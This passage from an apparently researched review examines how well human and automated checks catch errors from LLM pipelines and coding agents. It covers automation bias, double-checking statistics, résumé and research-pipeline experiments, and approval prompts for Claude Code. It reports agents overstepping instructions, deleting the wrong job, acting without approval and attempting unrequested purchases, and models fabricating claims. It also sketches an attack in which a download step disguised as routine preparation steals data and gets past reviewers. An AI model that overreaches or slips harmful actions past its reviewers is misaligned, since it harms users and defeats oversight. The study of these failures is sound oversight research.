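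In *Automation bias and errors: are crews better than individuals?* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and colleagues had students do a simulated flight task alone or in pairs. Pairs were just as likely as individuals to miss events that the automated system failed to report, and just as likely to follow its instructions when other instruments contradicted them. Training about automation bias made students less likely to follow contradicted instructions, but no less likely to miss events. In 2001, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested professional pilots in a simulator, and a second crew member did not eliminate the errors there either. Both crew members see the same automated output, so the second person's check is not fully independent of the first's.

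The effect can be very large in medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Rated correctly with a right suggestion | Rated correctly with a wrong suggestion |
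|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists got fewer than half of the mammograms right when the suggestion was wrong. The study was a simulation, and radiologists might soon stop trusting a real product that was wrong 30% of the time.

Randomised trials have since tested the effects of wrong advice from LLMs. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a preprint from August 2025, examined whether doctors trained in AI are still vulnerable when they can choose whether to use it. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes the trial. Forty-four physicians who had completed a 20-hour AI course worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT (GPT-4o). For one group,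 its suggestions had no errors. For the other, the researchers had inserted serious errors into some of them. About 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, and the group that received flawed advice scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning.

So the doctors were still susceptible to bad advice after a 20-hour course. However, the trial compared bad advice with good advice and had no group without advice. Some of the gap may come from good advice helping, so the trial can't show how much worse the doctors did than they would have unaided. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulation with 223 healthcare professionals in which wrong AI recommendations made accuracy significantly lower than it was without AI. The same review reports that people defer more when an output is harder to verify.

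Explanations may not help reviewers catch errors, even though they give reviewers something to check. In a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues, summarised in *AI Consilium* (2026), systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that biased LLM answers greatly reduced the benefit doctors got from the model, and that further reasoning from the model did not restore it.

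Citations can make a checker more likely to miss an error. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which 46 physicians answered dermatology questions. Each physician answered a question alone, then saw an LLM's answer with its sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and could change their own answer. Overall accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% with the LLM's help. But in cases where the physician had first answered correctly and the LLM was wrong, physicians who found no support for the LLM's answer in its sources kept their own answer 23 times out of 25. Those who thought a source supported the LLM's answer kept their own only 8 times out of 23.

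The convincing citations were not randomly assigned, and they may have accompanied harder questions or wrong answers that were closer to the truth. The samples are also small. Even so, a drop from 92% to 35% is hard to attribute to chance, and it suggests that a reviewer can become more confident in a wrong answer after checking its sources.

The study's counts also give a catch rate if we treat the physicians as reviewers of the LLM. The LLM was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions. The physicians had the right answer in 48 of those 92 before they saw its advice, and in 31 afterwards. So they caught about a third of the LLM's errors, but would have caught about half if they had kept their original answers. Their overall accuracy still rose because the LLM was right in the other 644 decisions.

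In a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues, also summarised in *AI Consilium*, doctors did better with an AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first or second opinion. But doctors using the AI did not clearly beat the AI alone. This may reflect a similar trade-off, in which the errors that doctors corrected were roughly balanced by the correct answers that they overruled or failed to adopt.

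### The arithmetic of two checkers

Two checkers are much better than one if they miss different errors. *Double-Checking* explains why they may miss the same ones. One person's mental slips are independent of another's, but a badly printed label or a screen with a barely visible decimal point is likely to mislead both.

Write *m* for the share of errors that one checker misses. If two checkers' misses are independent, then

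P(both miss) = *m* × *m* = *m*².

In the 2026 nursing trial, a nurse checking alone caught 66.3% of errors, so *m* is 0.337. If two nurses' misses were independent, the pair would miss *m*², or about 11.4%, of errors. The pairs in the trial caught 77.7% and missed 22.3%, almost twice as many as independence predicts.

At the other extreme, two nurses who always missed the same errors would catch no more than one nurse, 66.3%. The trial's result lies about halfway between 66.3% and 88.6%. The correlation between the two nurses' misses, which is 0 for independent misses and 1 for identical ones, expresses this exactly:

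correlation = (P(both miss) − *m*²) / (*m* × (1 − *m*)) = (0.223 − 0.114) / (0.337 × 0.663) ≈ 0.49.

This calculation assumes that each nurse checked as well in a pair as alone, so that the whole shortfall comes from shared misses.

### Errors that are hard for everyone

A correlation of 0.49 can arise even if the nurses did not influence each other. Suppose that half of the errors are easy and any nurse misses 1% of them, while the other half are hard and any nurse misses 67%. On average, a nurse misses 34%. Two nurses working independently would both miss almost none of the easy errors and about 45% (0.67 × 0.67) of the hard ones. Together, they would miss 22.4% of all errors, which is nearly the same as the trial's result.

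In general, if errors differ in how likely people are to miss them, then

average P(both miss) = (average miss rate)² + variance of the miss rate between errors.

The variance measures how much the errors differ in difficulty. If it is zero, the formula reduces to *m*². In the example, the miss rates lie 0.33 on either side of the average, so the variance is 0.33², or about 0.109. That is the entire gap between the 11% expected if checkers missed errors independently and the 22% that the pairs missed.

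Some errors are much harder to catch than others. In the trial by Douglass and colleagues, single checks caught 54% of wrong vials but only 9% of wrong doses. Two checkers can therefore miss the same hard-to-spot error, and 45% of the Swiss nurses agreed that two people sometimes make the same mistake during a double-check.

Visual search allows a purer test, because researchers can show the same display twice. Li, Hulleman and Wolfe (2024), in *Errors in visual search*, asked people to find a letter T among Ls and repeated every display later in the session. If misses are random, the share of targets missed both times should equal the first miss rate multiplied by the second. The results matched this prediction when the letters were clear and white on a grey background. When the letters varied in brightness and the background was mottled, roughly like a mammogram, the share of targets missed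 both times was higher than chance would predict, and those targets were mainly faint ones.

Hulleman, Sergi and Wolfe (2026), in *Deterministic miss errors in visual search are due to the target*, then asked whether the display or the letter caused the repeated misses. Twenty-two people searched displays that could contain two Ts, and saw each display twice. When both Ts stood out, people missed a T both times in 4.8% of the displays, about what chance predicts. When one T was faint, the figure was 17.8%, and the excess came from people missing the same letter again. In both experiments, the same person did both searches, so the repeated misses could partly reflect that person's own weaknesses. But a faint letter is faint for everybody, so a second person would probably have trouble with it too.

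People and LLMs can also find the same cases difficult. In the study by Chanda and colleagues, physicians gave their first answers before seeing the LLM's, so the LLM could not have influenced them. These answers were right 71% of the time overall and 73% of the time when the LLM was right, but only 52% of the time when the LLM was wrong and a reviewer would have needed to correct it.

### Why the nursing trial can't separate the causes

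Either shared difficulty or social loafing would explain the pairs' 77.7% catch rate in the trial. If each nurse's catch rate fell from 66% to 53% in a pair and their misses were independent, the pair would miss 0.47 × 0.47, or 22%, of errors. Less loafing combined with some shared misses would give the same result. The pair's catch rate alone is therefore not enough to work out both how much each nurse slackened and how much their misses overlapped. That would require knowing which errors each nurse in a pair caught, and how often nurses miss those same errors when they work alone and expect no help.

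The results by experience narrow the possible explanations a little. More experienced nurses caught 63.2% of errors alone, which predicts 86.5% for two independent checkers, and their double-checks caught 82.5%. If they worked equally hard in both conditions, the correlation between their misses was only about 0.17. Early-career nurses caught 73% alone and 67% with a double-check. Shared blind spots can't explain that drop on their own, because two nurses with identical blind spots would still catch 73%. Either at least one nurse did worse in the pair than alone, or the difference is due to chance, which the wide confidence intervals allow.

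The loafing that the trial measured doesn't seem to be enough to explain the missed errors either. First checkers caught roughly 58% of errors. If two early-career nurses each caught that share and their misses were independent, together they would have caught about 82%. The pairs caught only 67%, which means the second nurse caught only about nine of the 42 errors in every 100 that the first had missed. Those 42 were probably harder than average, and the second nurse may also have been relying on the first.

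## What happens to errors when people review the steps of an LLM pipeline?

A reviewer in an LLM pipeline may get a page of fluent text with several errors in it, and any errors they miss pass to the next step. The most direct way to measure how much this review helps is to run the same pipeline with and without the checkpoint and count the errors in both. Researchers have rarely done this, but two experiments from 2026 come close, one with résumés and the other with social science papers.

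### Rewriting résumés

Takano tested the interview pipeline described earlier with ten fictional résumés. Each came with an answer sheet listing what the candidate had done and some plausible things they had not, such as earning a certificate or using a particular tool. Takano paired every résumé with two job advertisements, one close to the candidate's background and one further from it. Each advertisement asked for one thing the candidate lacked, as bait.

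Every pairing went through the pipeline three times under each of three conditions, for a total of 180 runs. In the automated baseline, the model received an ordinary prompt and nobody checked its work. In another condition, Takano added a prompt guardrail, an instruction not to add unsupported facts, strengthen qualifiers or present experience in one field as experience in another. In the checkpoint condition, the model received the baseline prompt, and a person corrected each résumé before the next step used it. The same person also reviewed the interview questions, but the paper reports results only for the résumés. A language model from a different company compared each résumé with the answer sheet and counted the unsupported claims.

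The baseline made at least one unsupported claim in 58 of its 60 résumés, and averaged 6.80 per résumé. For example, the fictional résumés had no names, so the model made one up in six cases.

In the checkpoint condition, the résumés started with almost the same number of errors, averaging 6.88 unsupported claims each. Review reduced this to 2.82, so the reviewer removed 59% of the errors and may have noticed a few more without correcting them. After review, 45 of the 60 résumés (75%) still contained at least one unsupported claim. Only 14 of the 58 résumés that had errors before review had none afterward. The share of affected résumés was lower with review in nine of the 20 pairings, higher in one and the same in ten, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance (*p* = 0.022).

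The 45 résumés that still had errors had nearly four each. If the remaining errors had fallen at random, only about 6% of the résumés would have been clean, but 25% were. The reviewer evidently corrected some résumés thoroughly and left several errors in others. Some were probably harder to begin with. The model made more errors for candidates with two careers (7.92 per résumé, against 6.12 for the rest), and it tended to merge the careers, for example by giving a designer who also did web development the title "Design Engineer".

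How many errors the reviewer removed depended on the kind of error:

| Unsupported claim | Before review | After review | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented identity, such as a name | 6 | 0 | 100% |
| Item the answer sheet lists as absent | 47 | 14 | 70.2% |
| Real claim altered, such as a bigger role | 94 | 34 | 63.8% |
| Limiting word dropped, such as "basic" | 22 | 10 | 54.5% |
| New claim with no basis in the original | 244 | 111 | 54.5% |
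| All | 413 | 169 | 59.1% |

An invented name at the top of a page is much easier to spot than a dropped word or a plausible new claim. The new claims matter most in practice because they make up about two-thirds of the errors that remained. The 100% catch rate for invented names is based on only six cases, and its 95% confidence interval extends down to 54%.

### How far one reviewer's results can be trusted

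The reviewer was Takano, who had also designed the experiment. Takano used the answer sheet, checked items in a fixed order (numbers first, then credentials, qualifiers and so on) and stopped after about two and a half hours to avoid fatigue. Takano could in principle have spotted every error, so must have missed the 41% that remained, judged them acceptable or failed to correct them fully. A careers adviser with no answer sheet would probably do worse. Candidates might do better, but they also have a motive to leave flattering errors uncorrected.

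Even under these conditions, Takano made mistakes while reviewing. He or she approved one résumé and one set of interview questions without edits, skipped another set of questions, and introduced an error into a résumé that had none. Only the unedited résumé and the introduced error affect the published figures, and they hardly change them. But Takano had written the review procedure and knew that the study was about reviewing. Someone who had to clear a queue of résumés every day would probably make more mistakes.

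The count of errors is also uncertain. Takano judged 20 résumés without seeing the judging model's verdicts, and agreed with the model on 17. A second look at the other three showed that the model had been wrong on two and Takano on one. All three disagreements were about whether a phrase was an embellishment or a fair paraphrase. Most of the errors in the table are roughly of that kind, so some of the new claims left in after review may be phrases that a reasonable reader would accept. This would make the reviewer's true catch rate somewhat higher than 59%.

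In the experiment, one careful and well-equipped reviewer removed more than half of the model's fabrications but still left some in most documents. Because there was only one reviewer, the experiment can't show how much reviewers differ, or whether a typical one would remove 30% of fabrications or 80%.

### A sentence in the prompt did at least as well

With the guardrail, the résumés averaged 0.92 unsupported claims, 86% fewer than the baseline, and half had none. With the checkpoint, they averaged 2.82 after review, and a quarter had none. The difference in the share of résumés with unsupported claims could be due to chance (*p* = 0.21), but the guardrail needs no reviewer. Neither method made the résumés noticeably less useful, and both kept more than 99% of the candidates' real claims.

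Takano argues that the checkpoint is still worth having because it gave near-certain protection against the worst errors, which are invented identities and false claims to meet the advertisement's bait requirement. The data support this only weakly. The résumés written under the guardrail contained no invented identities either. Before review, 47% of the résumés claimed to meet the bait requirement. After review, one in 57 still did, compared with three in 57 under the guardrail, so the checkpoint did better by only two résumés.

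The reviewer did best where the procedure specified exactly what to look for. The last step of the review was to go through the advertisement's requirements one at a time, and the reviewer removed nearly every false claim that the candidate met one. For absent items that the advertisement did not mention, the reviewer only reduced the rate from 0.35 to 0.21 per résumé, whereas there were none under the guardrail.

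Takano recommends using the guardrail and the checkpoint together but did not test the combination. If the reviewer removed 59% of the 0.92 errors per résumé that remain under the guardrail, about 0.4 would be left. The actual number may be higher, because most of the remaining errors are plausible new claims, of which the reviewer removed only 54.5%, and because people tend to miss more errors when errors are rare. Takano also suggests that the guardrail would reduce the burden of review by 86%. It would reduce the editing by about that much, but the reviewer would still have to read every line to find any errors.

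In a smaller test with a newer model, Claude Fable 5, 18 of the 20 résumés written with the ordinary prompt contained unsupported claims, with an average of 4.65 per résumé. None of these claims was an invented identity. So better models may stop making the errors that reviewers catch most easily but keep making ones that reviewers often miss.

### Automated social science

Zhu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need*, tested a much longer pipeline. Their system, HLER, starts with a dataset, generates a research question, chooses a statistical method, runs the analysis and writes a paper. They ran two versions 100 times each, with the runs spread over four datasets. Both versions used Claude Sonnet 4.6, the same language model Takano used.

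In the unconstrained version, the model wrote its own code to prepare and analyse the data, and each step followed the last automatically. In the constrained version, deterministic code handled the data and the statistics, and the pipeline stopped at three human gates, where a person chose the research question, reviewed the plan for telling cause from correlation (which economists call the identification strategy), and decided whether the finished paper should go out.

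Three experts then judged each run, by majority vote, on whether the data could answer the question, whether the identification strategy was credible, and whether the text matched the results.

| | Unconstrained | Three gates and deterministic code |
|---|---|---|
| Question feasible | 37% | 83% |
| Identification credible | 31% | 65% |
| Text and results consistent | 29% | 78% |
| Critical failure | 72% | 16% |

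The experts also assigned each failed run a main cause. Fabrications, such as invented references, fell from 21 runs to three, misreported results from 18 to three, infeasible questions from 17 to four, and bad identification from 15 to five. The gap between the two versions was widest for a population register from Qing-dynasty China, where the failure rate dropped from 88% to 16%. Zhu and colleagues think the model had the least information about this dataset, since a search of the medical literature found only two papers that mention it.

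A drop from 72% to 16% is far too large to be due to chance. But it doesn't measure what people contributed, because the constrained version had deterministic code as well as gates.

### What the gates add by themselves

To separate the effects of the gates and the deterministic code, Zhu and colleagues ran the pipeline another 80 times on two of the datasets. They did 20 runs with both, 20 with each one alone, and 20 with neither. The table shows how many runs in each group failed.

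| | With human gates | Without human gates |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic data processing | 4 of 20 (20%) | 7 of 20 (35%) |
| Model-written data processing | 9 of 20 (45%) | 14 of 20 (70%) |

Runs with gates failed less often in both rows. Overall, 21 of 40 runs failed without gates and 13 of 40 failed with them. If gates made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur about 11% of the time, so the result is not significant at the usual 5% level. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of gates runs from a failure rate about one percentage point higher to one 41 points lower. The gates probably help, but the experiment is too small to measure by how much.

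The case for deterministic code is stronger. With it, 11 of 40 runs failed, against 23 of 40 without it (*p* = 0.01). Oddly, though, the experts in the main experiment blamed data processing for just one failure in each version. Perhaps badly prepared data caused later problems, such as text that disagreed with the results, and the experts recorded those as the main cause.

Zhu and colleagues suggest that gates and deterministic code work better together than their separate effects would predict. Removing both raised the failure rate by 50 percentage points, while removing each alone raised it by 15 and 25 points, which add up to 40. The 10-point difference amounts to two runs in a group of 20, and they rightly call the finding exploratory.

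The people at the gates made choices as well as looking for errors. *HLER* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes an earlier version of the system that offered the researcher several candidate questions. Over 14 runs, it proposed 79 questions, of which ten were infeasible. The researcher picked one per run and could ask for a new batch. Picking the best of five or six questions will improve the paper without correcting anything in it. Part of the gates' apparent effect may therefore come from good choices, which a checkpoint that only allows "approve" or "reject" would not provide.

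### When a rejected paper counts as a success

In the results table, only 65% of the constrained runs had a credible identification strategy. This seems contradictory at first, because 35 out of 100 failed on that criterion, yet only 16 counted as failures.

The scoring rule explains this. Zhu and colleagues counted a run as a failure only if the pipeline approved or advanced an output with a critical defect. If a person at a gate found the defect and refused to approve the paper, the run counted as a success because the error went no further.

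In one of the paper's examples, the system tested whether a rural health insurance scheme in China had reduced inflammation by comparing rural and urban people before and after the scheme began. This comparison is valid only if the two groups would otherwise have changed in the same way. A statistical test, run by deterministic code, showed that they were already diverging before the scheme began. The model's early drafts played down this problem and tried to repair the analysis, while later rounds of automated review gave it more weight. At the last checkpoint, the researcher declined to approve the manuscript. The run produced no usable study, but it kept a false conclusion from circulating and was counted as a success.

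This is a reasonable way to measure how much bad research gets out, but a poor way to measure how often the system works, because a gatekeeper who refused every paper would have a failure rate of 0%. The unconstrained version had no gate to stop papers, so all of its flawed papers counted against it. The same rule applies to the 80-run experiment, where some of the gates' 20-point advantage may come from papers that were refused at a gate.

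At least 19 constrained runs failed the identification criterion but did not count as failures. Refusals at a gate probably account for most of them, but perhaps not all. In another example, the system studied whether health insurance for urban employees led older people to use more outpatient care. The final draft said it could show only an association. The experts might have marked such a paper down on identification without considering the defect critical.

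The published percentages allow a rough reconstruction of what happened to each 100 runs:

| | Unconstrained | Three gates and deterministic code |
|---|---|---|
| Met all three criteria | 28 | 26 to 65 |
| Counted as a failure | 72 | 16 |
| Missed a criterion but not counted as a failure | 0 | 19 to 58 |

The ranges are wide because the paper doesn't report how often a run missed more than one criterion. The low figure of 26 is right only if no run missed more than one, which is hard to believe because a study that the data can't support will seldom have a credible identification strategy. The true number is probably closer to 65. If so, the constrained version produced perhaps twice as many sound papers as the unconstrained one and released far fewer bad ones. That is still a good result, but less dramatic than a drop from 72% to 16%.

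If every uncounted run was a refusal, the gates stopped between 54% (19 of 35) and 78% (58 of 74) of flawed studies. This range includes Takano's 59%, but the two aren't really comparable because Takano's percentage is of single claims, not whole studies.

A fairer report would give four numbers for each version: sound papers released, flawed papers released, flawed papers stopped and sound papers stopped. Zhu and colleagues don't report the last number, the false rejections. It would also help to know which gate stopped each paper, because stopping a paper at the first gate avoids the rest of the work.

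Little is also known about the people who reviewed the steps at the gates. The study did not record how long they spent on each decision or whether two reviewers would have agreed. The experts who judged the runs were not supposed to know which version each came from, but they could have inferred that a run came from a version with gates if its record ended with a refusal at one.

### Online volunteers and an agent's plan

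Neither of these experiments shows what ordinary users do at a checkpoint. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 paid online participants used an agent for six everyday tasks, such as booking a flight or setting an alarm. The agent wrote a plan, then carried it out in a simulation. One group could edit the plan before it ran. A second group had to approve each action, and could also correct or replace it. A third group did both, and a fourth only watched the agent work.

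| Share of tasks carried out correctly | No review | Approve each action | Edit the plan | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six tasks | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |
| Exchange currency (flawed plan) | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| Plan a trip to Japan (good plan, agent often picks the wrong itinerary) | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |
| Change an alarm (good plan) | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |

Overall, review made no significant difference. It helped with some tasks and did harm in others, and the effects roughly cancelled out.

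Reviewers helped when the error appeared at a point where they could act on it. In the currency task, the plan combined two transactions into one step, and the agent then left one of them out. Participants who could only approve actions had no way to add the missing step, and none of them got the task right. Those who could edit the plan sometimes split the step in two, but around nine in ten of them still got the wrong result. In the Japan trip task, the plan was fine, but the agent later chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. Having participants approve each action raised the success rate from 6% to 23%. They therefore corrected less than a fifth of the trips that would otherwise have gone wrong, even though they could compare the itinerary with the request.

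False rejections made results worse in the alarm task. The agent's plan was already correct and succeeded 95% of the time when left alone. When participants could edit the plan, they made unnecessary changes, and success fell to 75%. The plans for the flight and the trip were also correct at the start and came out slightly worse on average.

He and colleagues used GPT-3.5-turbo, a very weak model by current standards. A modern agent would make fewer mistakes in tasks this simple, so reviewers would have less to repair. If people still edited good plans as freely as these participants did, review could easily make the results worse on balance, though they might edit less once they learned that the plans were usually right. The participants were also paid an hourly rate and a bonus of five pence per correct result, in a simulation where a wrong booking cost them nothing. Someone spending their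 own money on a trip would presumably read the itinerary more carefully.

### Scripted reviewers

In *AutoResearchClaw*, Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) compared seven levels of human involvement in a 23-step pipeline that writes machine-learning papers, using the same ten topics for each level. They scored the finished papers from 1 to 10 and accepted those with at least 5.

| Points of intervention | Valid runs out of 10 | Papers accepted |
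|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 2 |
| Three fixed gates | 10 | 5 |
| Six chosen points | 8 | 7 |
| Eight stages, at the boundaries between phases | 7 | 3 |
| All 23 stages | 10 | 5 |
| Three early points only | 8 | 3 |
| Three late points only | 6 | 3 |

The researchers conclude that well-placed advice at a few points works better than either full automation or approval at every stage. However, they scripted the expert advice in advance instead of using live reviewers, so the experiment shows how much good advice helps but not whether a reviewer would have noticed the problem and thought of the advice.

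The samples are also very small, and the difference between seven accepted papers out of ten and two out of ten could still be chance (*p* = 0.07). The comparison between intervening at six points and at all 23 stages is also puzzling, because the 23 include the six and most of the additional interventions were simple approvals. It isn't clear why approving a step should make a paper worse. Liu and colleagues suggest that the approvals "add noise without information", but with ten topics per level, chance is at least as good an explanation.

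One of their cases shows why a person might help. The pipeline was supposed to compare eight ways of testing a statistical model on small samples. Without intervention, all eight gave an error of exactly zero, which meant that the experiment had gone wrong. An automatic check flagged the identical results, but the run continued. Another check, meant to catch made-up numbers, passed the paper because the zeros were real measurements. In the version with advice at six points, the script included an instruction to make sure that the methods gave different results, and the resulting paper had differences to compare. A researcher who saw a table of eight zeros would very likely have raised the same problem.

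### Why there are so few clean tests

Other projects vary human involvement without counting the errors that people catch. *Agent Laboratory* (2025) can run by itself or stop after each subtask so that a person can let it continue or send the work back with notes. Liu and colleagues report that its developers found that human participation improved quality. In *PaperClaw* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026), an LLM judge rated papers as strong both with and without human refinement, but readers can infer little from those ratings about errors in either set of papers.

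Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Autoresearch*, used a design that would suit a test of checkpoints well. They let an agent work alone on a set of test problems for five rounds, then split the run into two copies. A researcher guided one copy from the sixth round on, and the other continued without help. Both copies had the same history, so later differences could not come from a lucky or unlucky start. Guidance made the problems harder for other AI systems to solve, which was the aim, but the study did not measure how many mistakes the researcher found. Anyone whose pipeline saves its state could split runs the same way just before a checkpoint and compare the errors that reach the end with and without review.

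Developers often add human checkpoints before anyone has tested whether they improve accuracy. *meta-pipe* (2026), a ten-stage pipeline for reviewing medical research, has five mandatory ones. Its developers describe them as a way to build trust in answers to new questions, and write that their validation study has yet to show whether oversight "improves or degrades overall pipeline accuracy."

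## Do people stop harmful actions when an agent asks for approval?

An approval prompt is much quicker to read than a résumé or a research paper, so a harmful action should be easier to stop than an error in one of those documents. But agents that need permission for single actions ask very often, and the short prompt may not make clear what the action will do.

### What an approval prompt shows

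Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, does much of its work through shell commands, which are typed instructions to the computer. Anthropic's documentation shows the approval prompt for one command, with a short description ("Run the test suite"), the command itself (`npm test`) and the question "Do you want to proceed?" The user can answer yes, answer yes and stop further questions about similar commands, switch to an automatic reviewer called auto mode, or answer no.

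When a person approves actions, the agent can still read files, search them, and run a fixed set of harmless commands, such as listing a folder's contents, without asking. It asks before running most other shell commands and before changing files, although one approval can cover all file changes until the session ends. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), each developer makes dozens or hundreds of these decisions per day.

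Most approval prompts in commercial products show only the raw command on a single line, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). A command can be accurate without showing what it will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found that uninformative prompts contributed to 31 of them. For example, `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but a user who approves it allows whatever code the script contains. In 80 of the reports, the agent acted without asking anyone, because some users turn the prompts off rather than answer hundreds in a session.

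The description above the command is less helpful than it seems, because the agent writes it. Human users read these descriptions, but Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the company hides them from its automatic reviewer so that the agent can't talk the reviewer into a bad decision.

### One dangerous command among the routine ones

In August 2026, Anthropic published a test of how often people refuse a dangerous command. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one approval prompt, and the vendor recorded the tester's answer. The dangerous command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

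Only 143 of the 1,053 testers (13.6%) refused. Anthropic also gave the same commands to auto mode's classifier, a model that decides whether to allow an action, and it blocked 937 (89%). The published counts are enough to work out how the two sets of decisions overlapped:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
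| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers would have added almost nothing to the classifier. Requiring approval from both for every command would have stopped 943 commands, six more than the classifier alone. Testers refused 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it allowed, so the commands that the classifier missed seem to have been harder for people too. Someone who saw only the few commands that a classifier was unsure about might do better.

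The 13.6% comes from over a thousand testers, so chance has little effect on it (the 95% confidence interval is about 12% to 16%). It is less clear how well the figure applies to other people and commands. Anthropic published it to justify making auto mode the default, so the company had an interest in people scoring low and the classifier scoring high. Anthropic doesn't list the commands or explain how it chose them. Auto mode targets actions that are irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's own environment, and it would do well on obvious examples of these.

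The classifier did less well on real cases. In Anthropic's earlier evaluation, it missed 17% of 52 actions in which Claude had overstepped its instructions. Employees had refused some of those actions themselves, so people do stop some of them. Anthropic wrote at the time that auto mode was "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action.

The testers also worked in an environment built for the study, so a wrong answer could not damage anything of theirs. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, and found that people adjust their scrutiny to how important the task is and what the action could do. Developers with their own work at risk would probably refuse more than 13.6% of commands like these.

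The dangerous command should also have been easier to catch because the testers knew someone was evaluating them and the command was unrelated to their task. In real use, an agent's overreach often looks like the next step of the task. In a case from Anthropic's incident log, a user told the agent to "cancel my job", and the agent picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. An approval prompt for that deletion would have appeared to match the user's request.

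In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, an independent commentary on Anthropic's post, Willison (2026) accepts that people who must click "OK" every few steps won't keep an agent safe. Willison also notes that the classifier would still have let 11% of the commands through, and describes an attack that might get past any reviewer. A software package comes with instructions to download model files before running its tests, and the download program secretly steals data. The command would look like ordinary preparation to a person as well.

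### Fewer refusals as the prompts continue

Anthropic's testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts. The classifier's rate stayed the same. The obvious explanation is habituation, in which people respond less to something the more often they see it. Testers may also have missed dangerous commands because they had seen a long run of harmless ones by then, and people tend to miss rare targets.

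However, Anthropic doesn't report that it assigned session lengths at random. The testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked quickly from the start. If so, they would refuse less often than the others even if nobody's attention had faded. A fairer test would randomly assign each tester to see the dangerous command after either five prompts or 50.

Fatigue within the session also can't explain most of the failures, because about 83% of testers approved the dangerous command even early in it. Some may have already formed a habit of approving requests in their own work.

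Some evidence suggests that people gradually approve more agent actions over months. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed pull requests from coding agents, for a total of 11,429 reviews. They approved 30.1% in the first half of their reviews and 36.8% in the second. From the earliest tenth of reviews to the latest, approval rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and comments on the code fell by 22%. Over roughly the same months, approval of pull requests written by people in the same projects fell, so reviewers hadn't simply become more lenient in general.

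The agents may have improved, though, and the study doesn't directly measure the quality of their code. Yu and colleagues argue that the drop in comments suggests habituation, since reviewers who had merely learned to trust an agent would still inspect its work as closely. But better code would also draw fewer comments. Their stronger evidence is that approval rose with the number of reviews a person had done but hardly at all with the calendar date. If the agents' improvement were the cause, approval should have risen with the date, although the two effects are hard to separate because each person's later reviews also come later in the year.

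*Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026) also found a steady rise in approval in AI code review, but not the expected sign of habituation, a decline in the language of reviewers' comments. The rise in approval therefore seems fairly well established, but its cause remains uncertain.

### What people approve in their own projects

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from 93% in its earlier post. The high rate is weak evidence that users miss harmful actions, because most of the commands are probably harmless. By contrast, users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents before starting work.

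Users of the same product react very differently to plans and permission prompts. They see a plan before the work starts, in ordinary language, and probably have an opinion about it, whereas a permission prompt appears in the middle of the work and concerns a detail. But many users may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, not because they found a mistake. In the *Plan-Then-Execute* experiment, participants who could edit plans often changed correct ones. The 39% figure shows that people engage with plans, but not that they catch 13 times as many errors in them as in commands.

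Many users have also arranged to see fewer prompts. By June 2026, about half of command-line users of Claude Code had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without approval, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than a stable preference. A busy user who clicks "don't ask again" may therefore create a permanent rule that they would not have chosen at a calmer time.

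Anthropic also looked for harm in real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. A model graded each session for damage that the user had not explicitly asked for. It found serious damage, such as deleted rows in a live database, in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. Unlike the testers, these users were working on real projects. But they chose their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have done so because their work was riskier. The percentages describe only flagged sessions, so serious harm is presumably much rarer in ordinary use.

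### A day with an overeager assistant

People from outside the software industry did much better in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). The 113 participants supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and errands. Of the 18 actions the assistant attempted, 11 were part of the task, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport, and 7 went beyond it, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading the user's private messages. A plain sentence described each action.

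One group of 34 people had to approve or refuse every action. They blocked 59.6% of the excess actions and allowed 94.1% of the required ones.

The result depends partly on what counts as an error. Thirty of the 34 participants let the assistant phone the airport to confirm the flight. Nobody had asked for the call, but it seems unlikely to do much harm. The group blocked about 68% of the excess actions other than this call. They were most wary of a public post announcing that the user was travelling, which only seven approved.

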